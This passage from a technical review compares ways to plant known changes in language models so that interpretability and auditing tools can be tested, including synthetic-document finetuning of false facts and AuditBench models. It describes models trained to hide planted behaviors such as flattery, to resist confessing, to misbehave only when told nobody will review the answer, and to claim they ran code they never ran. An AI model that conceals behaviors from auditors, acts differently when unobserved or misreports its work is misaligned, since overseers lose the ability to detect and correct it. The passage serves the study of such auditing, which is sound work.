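Spieker and colleagues tested a related requirement on similarly accurate models of house prices and wine quality. If an explanation tool ranks different features first for two models, each model should be more sensitive than the other to its own top feature. The explanations violated this requirement in 66% to 76% of the cases where they disagreed. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such disagreements often come from the tool rather than the models. On the wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first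 for nearly every model, so the requirement almost never applied. Testers should therefore report how often a requirement applied as well as how often the tool violated it.

**Random weight changes.** Comparing an edit with a random change of the same size can show whether a tool detects the content of an edit or just any disturbance. "The same size" is a misleading standard, though, because an edit is aimed at particular inputs. If a random matrix N is multiplied by a key k with n numbers, the squared length of the result is on average:

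‖N‖²‖k‖² / n

An edit of the same size that is perfectly aligned with the key gives ‖N‖²‖k‖², so its effect is √n times as large as that of a random change. With keys of 10,000 numbers, a random change would move the layer's output for the edited subject as little as a hundredth as far. That might not change any answers, so the test would be very easy for a tool that reported nothing to pass.

For ROME, the tester can make a closer match by keeping the key part of the formula and replacing Λ with a random vector of the same length. Each key then shifts by the same amount as in the real edit, but in a random direction instead of towards "Rishi Sunak". Even this control may damage the model more or less than the real edit does, so the tester should measure how much the answers change under both.

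*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another by checking whether the two are more similar than unrelated control models are. According to the paper, controls that are too dissimilar make ordinary similarities look significant, while controls that are too similar hide real ones. In a test with edited facts, where the control is a random change, one that is too weak would make almost any report about the real edit look meaningful. One that is too strong could produce so many changes that a correct report no longer stood out.

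## Do other ways of planting a known change give a better answer key?

Other ways of planting a change each solve part of the problem, but none gives a complete answer key for a realistic model. Finetuning on synthetic documents lets a tester list many of a fact's consequences in advance, but the model also changes in ways the tester didn't list. Planting a behavior instead of a fact avoids the question of what the fact entails, but the training often leaves traces that make the behavior unusually easy to find. Models compiled from known programs have exact answer keys but do only simple tasks. Experiments on unedited models avoid the unintended changes that editing causes, but they can only test claims about what triggers a behavior.

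### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine of the facts contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five are technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete absorbing methane from the air. The other ten are false versions of recent events, half from before the model's training cutoff and half from after it.

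For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, for roughly $80 per fact. They then trained the model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The description settles some questions that a one-line edit leaves open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some mechanism might keep it the same, and the tester can specify which. Likewise, a tester who makes Rishi Sunak prime minister could write that Jeremy Hunt became chancellor as a result, and put Hunt in the answer key. Hunt's appointment then becomes part of the requested change, because the model learns it directly instead of having to infer it. This is fine for testing a tool, which requires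 knowing what the model contains, not that the model reasons well. The tester still has to confirm that the model learned each part of the description.

Slocum and colleagues compared the method with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 system prompts written to make the model accept the fact. They tested three things:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact in related tasks? A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
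- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the fact when told to question what it has learned, or when a second model argues against it for four turns?
- **Internal representation.** Do probes that separate true from false statements class the planted fact as true?

Synthetic documents did well on all three, except for some of the facts that contradict basic knowledge. Prompting did well on generality, but the model often dropped the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. It often planted one aspect of a story without connecting it to the rest, and using more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

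The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single sentences, such as one about the vote margin on a Kansas constitutional amendment. Without enough context, the model could not link the sentences. With more context, the internal state at the end of the subject also carried information about the other words, which made the edit less precise. The result is therefore evidence against using weight edits to plant a story, but weaker evidence about using them to plant a single fact, such as who leads a country.

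### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. After synthetic document finetuning, these probes mostly classified the planted fact as true and the original fact as false. A tester who scored the probes against real-world facts would count this as an error, although it may be a correct reading of the edited model.

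The second, stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the model, and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes recognized most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

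Slocum and colleagues interpret a probe's success as a sign that the model still represents the fact as false, and its failure as a sign of real belief. But they also found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for what is normal or typical, and that the generated training documents contain words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does. That probe may therefore have succeeded by detecting the style of the documents rather than disbelief.

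The model's behavior doesn't always show whether it believes the planted fact either. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that this is the core difficulty, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear beliefs that can be checked. An answer key for a planted fact should therefore list the model's answers to particular questions, since "the model believes in the inverse cube law" is too vague to grade a tool against.

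### How far a planted belief spreads

When a planted belief changes more of a model's other beliefs, the answer key has to list more consequences. The model with the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, which few testers would think to include. A key for a belief planted with synthetic documents is more likely to omit consequences that appeared, whereas the main risk with a ROME edit is that the key lists consequences that never appeared.

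The spread is also hard to predict. *What happens when you train models on false facts* measured it in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, after planting three false facts. One was incorrect advice on baking, another the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the third a claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where one is. For each fact, the study used a probe to estimate the probability that the model assigned to the claim itself, to 20 claims that it makes more likely, and to the negations of those 20. For the dwarf planet, one related claim was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table gives the average change in probability:

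| Planted fact | Model | The claim itself | Claims it makes more likely | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking advice | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Variable arithmetic | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

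In the larger model, only the claim about arithmetic clearly spread in the expected direction. For the dwarf planet, the probe rated both the related claims and their negations slightly less likely than before, which can't be right if its readings are probabilities. Either the model became less coherent or the probe is a poor measure of what it believes. This is one reason not to fill in an answer key from probe readings. Another is that doing so is circular when the tool under test is itself a probe.

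A belief planted through documents may also have little effect on what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs planted as facts.

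### Side effects of the documents

Training on synthetic documents also changes more than the planted fact. In the study of the two Llama models, the probe gave obviously true statements an average probability 0.88 higher than obviously false ones before the 8B model was trained. After training on the three false facts, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations barely changed it. The study concludes that the false content caused the drop, but training on mathematical reasoning texts also reduced the gap, to 0.75. At least part of the drop may therefore come from training on an unusual kind of text.

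Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that models finetuned on documents about a single false fact suffered related damage, losing much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. They asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities was real, and compared the average probability of the answer "real" for the two groups. The finetuned models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a tester who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

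The most awkward side effect is that the model mentions the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. For example, one of the 24 facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the trained model could mention it when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Including web texts in the training mixture reduces such mentions, as does starting each document with a fixed tag that the model is given as input but not trained to produce. The model then learns to bring up the fact after the tag and mostly not elsewhere. Even with both precautions, the models mentioned the subject of the planted fact somewhat more often than the original model did. They also often revealed the fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues warn that this could make tests of auditing tools artificially easy.

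Sutradhar and Roger propose a variant that needs only one training run. They train a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. The model should then accept any new fact placed there. They tested this with simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training. The share of answers that treated the fact as true without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The trained model also kept most of its ability to recognize invented entities.

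A tester could use such a model to switch a fact on and off without changing any weights between runs. Both runs would include all the weight changes from training, so those changes could not show up as a difference. But the prompt would contain the fact, so a tool could copy it from there, as with edits made by prompting. The planted belief is also weaker than after ordinary synthetic document finetuning, especially when a user disputes it.

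### Traces of narrow finetuning

Training a model on documents about one subject changes its activations even on text about other subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others had learned to give harmful advice, express a love of cats, or hide a secret word in a guessing game.

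They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their internal states:

δ̄ⱼ = average of ( hⱼ(finetuned) − hⱼ(original) )

Here hⱼ is the state in the middle layer at token j, and they used only the first five tokens of each text. They translated the average difference into words with Patchscopes. They also scaled it up and added it to the finetuned model's states while the model generated text. For the model finetuned on the false baking advice, the words from Patchscopes included "Culinary". When prompted for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model, with the difference added, wrote text resembling a baking manual.

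An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results did about as well when the comparison model had not yet been trained to chat, even though the difference between the two models then included all the effects of chat training.

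Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they removed the average difference from the states of three finetuned models. This worsened predictions on the training documents in all three and improved predictions on ordinary text in two.

The trace spills over into the activations on nearly every input, so a tool that reports "baking" while the model reads about football may be right. The trace also lets a tool identify the subject of the training documents without finding out what the model learned about it. In the study, the agent with access to the trace named the subject for most models but earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for only 30% of models.

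An answer key for such a model should therefore give a tool no credit for identifying only the subject. A stricter test would add a control model trained on true documents about the same subject. Both models would contain a trace of baking, but only one would have learned the wrong oven temperature. A tool that detects only the trace would give the same result for both.

Mixing in unrelated text weakens the trace. In three small models, adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The planted fact also became weaker in one of the three models. The recipe of Slocum and colleagues uses equal amounts, so it probably avoids much of the problem.

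Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A tool that does well on narrowly finetuned models may therefore fail on the models people use. The study did not test whether knowledge edits have the same problem, but ROME's strongly overconfident answers are a comparable shortcut.

### Planted behaviors

Some testers plant a behavior instead of a fact. The answer key is then a description of that behavior, so testers don't have to work out what would follow from it. Pope and colleagues used a prompt to give a model the traits of a narcissist. Training the behavior into the weights instead leaves nothing in the prompt for a tool to copy.

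Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection of such models, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or inventing citations. For each behavior, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method that only shows the model good responses or a stronger one, KTO, that also penalizes confessions.

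An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behavior. This rule handles spillover by not penalizing the agent for correctly reporting some other change. But it doesn't penalize false alarms either, so an agent that lists ten common worries about AI may sometimes be right by luck. The fair measure of a tool is therefore how much better the same agent does with it than without it.

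With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. The gain depended heavily on how the behavior had been planted. On models trained with synthetic documents, the agent using this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. On models trained with conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training.

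Tools that read or change activations show the same pattern. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, success averaged over five of these tools rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models, it was about 34% with or without the tools. Whether a tester found these tools helpful would therefore depend on the kind of model used. EditScope's results similarly depended on the editing method, since it recovered most ROME edits and hardly any AlphaEdit edits.

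The choice of planted behavior can also reverse a ranking of tools. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor. With it, the agent recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without it. But it recognized a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 without the tool.

Planted behaviors also have side effects. Some of the models that Minder and colleagues examined had learned to give risky financial advice, and this training made them misbehave in other areas too. The description of the planted behavior would not include those changes. This omission hardly matters for a benchmark that counts only whether the agent finds the planted behavior, but it would cause the same problem as with knowledge edits in a before-and-after test that also scores false alarms.

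### Checking that the behavior is there

A planted behavior is useful only if the model has it. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 situations designed to bring out each behavior, and found that each of the 56 models showed its planted behavior more often than the original Llama did. This is a lenient test, however, and training a model to hide a behavior may also weaken it.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked AuditBench models more strictly before using them to test their own method. They used the smaller versions, based on Qwen3-14B, that had learned their behaviors from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Before the main experiment, they registered criteria for how clearly a model had to show its documented behavior compared with the unmodified Qwen. They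 continued with seven models, which cover half of the benchmark's 14 behaviors.

If testers skip this check, they will count it as a miss when a tool correctly finds nothing in a model that lacks the behavior. The same happens when a knowledge edit fails. Registering the criteria in advance also prevents testers from dropping the models on which their own tool did badly.

Kane and colleagues finetune a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already tends to behave that way should need fewer weights to learn it. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen, even though the examples only resembled the planted behaviors. It can't discover a behavior nobody suspected, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it gives false alarms.

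They also designed useful controls. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious dangers, only when the prompt said that nobody would review the answer. Each had a control that was trained on the same user questions but always behaved well. Comparing the two models removes much of what both learned from the training, such as its subject and style, so the remaining difference is closer to the planted behavior than the difference between a finetuned model and its original. The match was imperfect because the misbehaving models trained on about twice as many examples as their controls. A tester could apply the same idea to knowledge edits by comparing two models in which the same method changed the same fact to different answers.

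### Models compiled from known programs

A tester can build a model from a program instead of training it. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each variable in the program gets its own place in the network's internal state, so the tester knows what the activations mean as well as what the network will output.

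A before-and-after test then consists of changing a line of the program and compiling it again. Suppose a program reads five letters, each of them x, y or z, and reports what share of them are x. The tester changes the program to report the share of y. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible inputs, and the answer stays the same only if an input contains equally many x's and y's. The number of such inputs, with k of each letter, is:

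Σ 5! / (k! · k! · (5 − 2k)!) = 1 + 20 + 30 = 51, for k = 0, 1 and 2

The answer key covers every input. The network's answer changes for exactly 192 inputs and stays the same for the other 51. If a tool reports a change for "xyzzz", one of the 51, the tester knows that the report is an error and not real spillover.

Compiled networks can sort a short list or count letters, but they hold no facts about prime ministers. They also keep their variables separate, whereas trained models often represent many concepts in overlapping ways, so a tool that succeeds on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one. A failure on a compiled network is more informative, provided that the tool was meant to work on networks of this kind. A tool that depends on a language model's ability to describe its own activations in words can't be tested this way.

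Training a small model on an artificial world, as Hase and colleagues did with their Bayesian reference answers, produces more natural weights, but the tester no longer knows exactly what the model has learned.

### Experiments on unedited models

The remaining option is to plant nothing. *Would this change your answer?* starts from odd behavior that real models already show and changes the prompt instead of the weights. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that for the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The researchers hypothesized that the names "max" and "min" misled the model. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b".

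An AI investigator runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behavior, at a cost of about $1 to $2. The answer key contains only their measured results, not the investigator's explanation, which may be partly wrong. Each entry is a claim that a certain change to the prompt would alter how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured difference was 50 points or more and as false if it was 15 or less, and the study leaves out anything in between. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so leaving out the middle range removes many labels that would depend on chance.

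The false claims are hard to identify by guessing, because the investigator had thought each one promising enough to test. Language models screened out claims whose prompt changed several things at once or where the behavior varied for no clear reason. The study's conclusions were the same without this screening.

No weights change, so there is no spillover between an original and an edited model, and no narrow finetuning to leave a trace. This may explain why the three activation-reading tools in the study gave no advantage, although similar tools had helped to find planted behaviors. But the tests also differ, because finding a planted behavior requires a tool to identify what is unusual about a model, whereas this test requires it to identify whether one thing causes another. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behavior. But for one tool, which describes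 activations in words, a language model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the change of prompt had mattered. A tool could therefore be good at reading what a model represents and still fail this test.

The answer key also covers only behavior. It can show that the parameter names caused Gemma's mistake, but not which layers were involved or what the model represented at the time. Tools that change the prompt or the activations can't be tested this way, because someone using them could run the experiment and see the answer.

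Kane and colleagues used natural behavior differently. An earlier automated search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues finetuned 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the model, Qwen showed the first behavior at 64% of the level it reached when all the add-on's weights were trained, and the other two at 0%. This agrees with the search, but such an answer key is less reliable for behaviors the search didn't find, since it may have missed them.

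### How the options compare

| Option | How exactly the tester knows the effect | How realistic the model is | What spillover remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one fact in the weights | Exactly for the requested answer; other answers only by asking the edited model | A real language model, changed in an artificial way | Missing consequences, damage to related facts, and overconfident answers after some methods |
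| Synthetic document finetuning | Well for what the documents state, once the tester confirms that the model learned it; poorly for what the model infers | A real language model that uses the fact much as it uses its own knowledge, if the fact is plausible | Unlisted consequences, unprompted mentions, a trace of the subject, and some confusion of true with false |
| Planting a behavior | A description of the behavior, after a check that the model shows it | A real language model, often easier to audit than one with a natural fault | Misbehavior in other areas, and traces that vary with the training method |
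| Compiling a program | Completely, including the internal variables | Very low: simple tasks and unusually tidy weights | None beyond what the changed program implies |
| Changing the prompt of an unedited model | Measured, within sampling error, for each change of prompt; nothing about the internals | High: natural behavior in an unmodified model | None in the weights, though a new prompt may change more than the intended feature |
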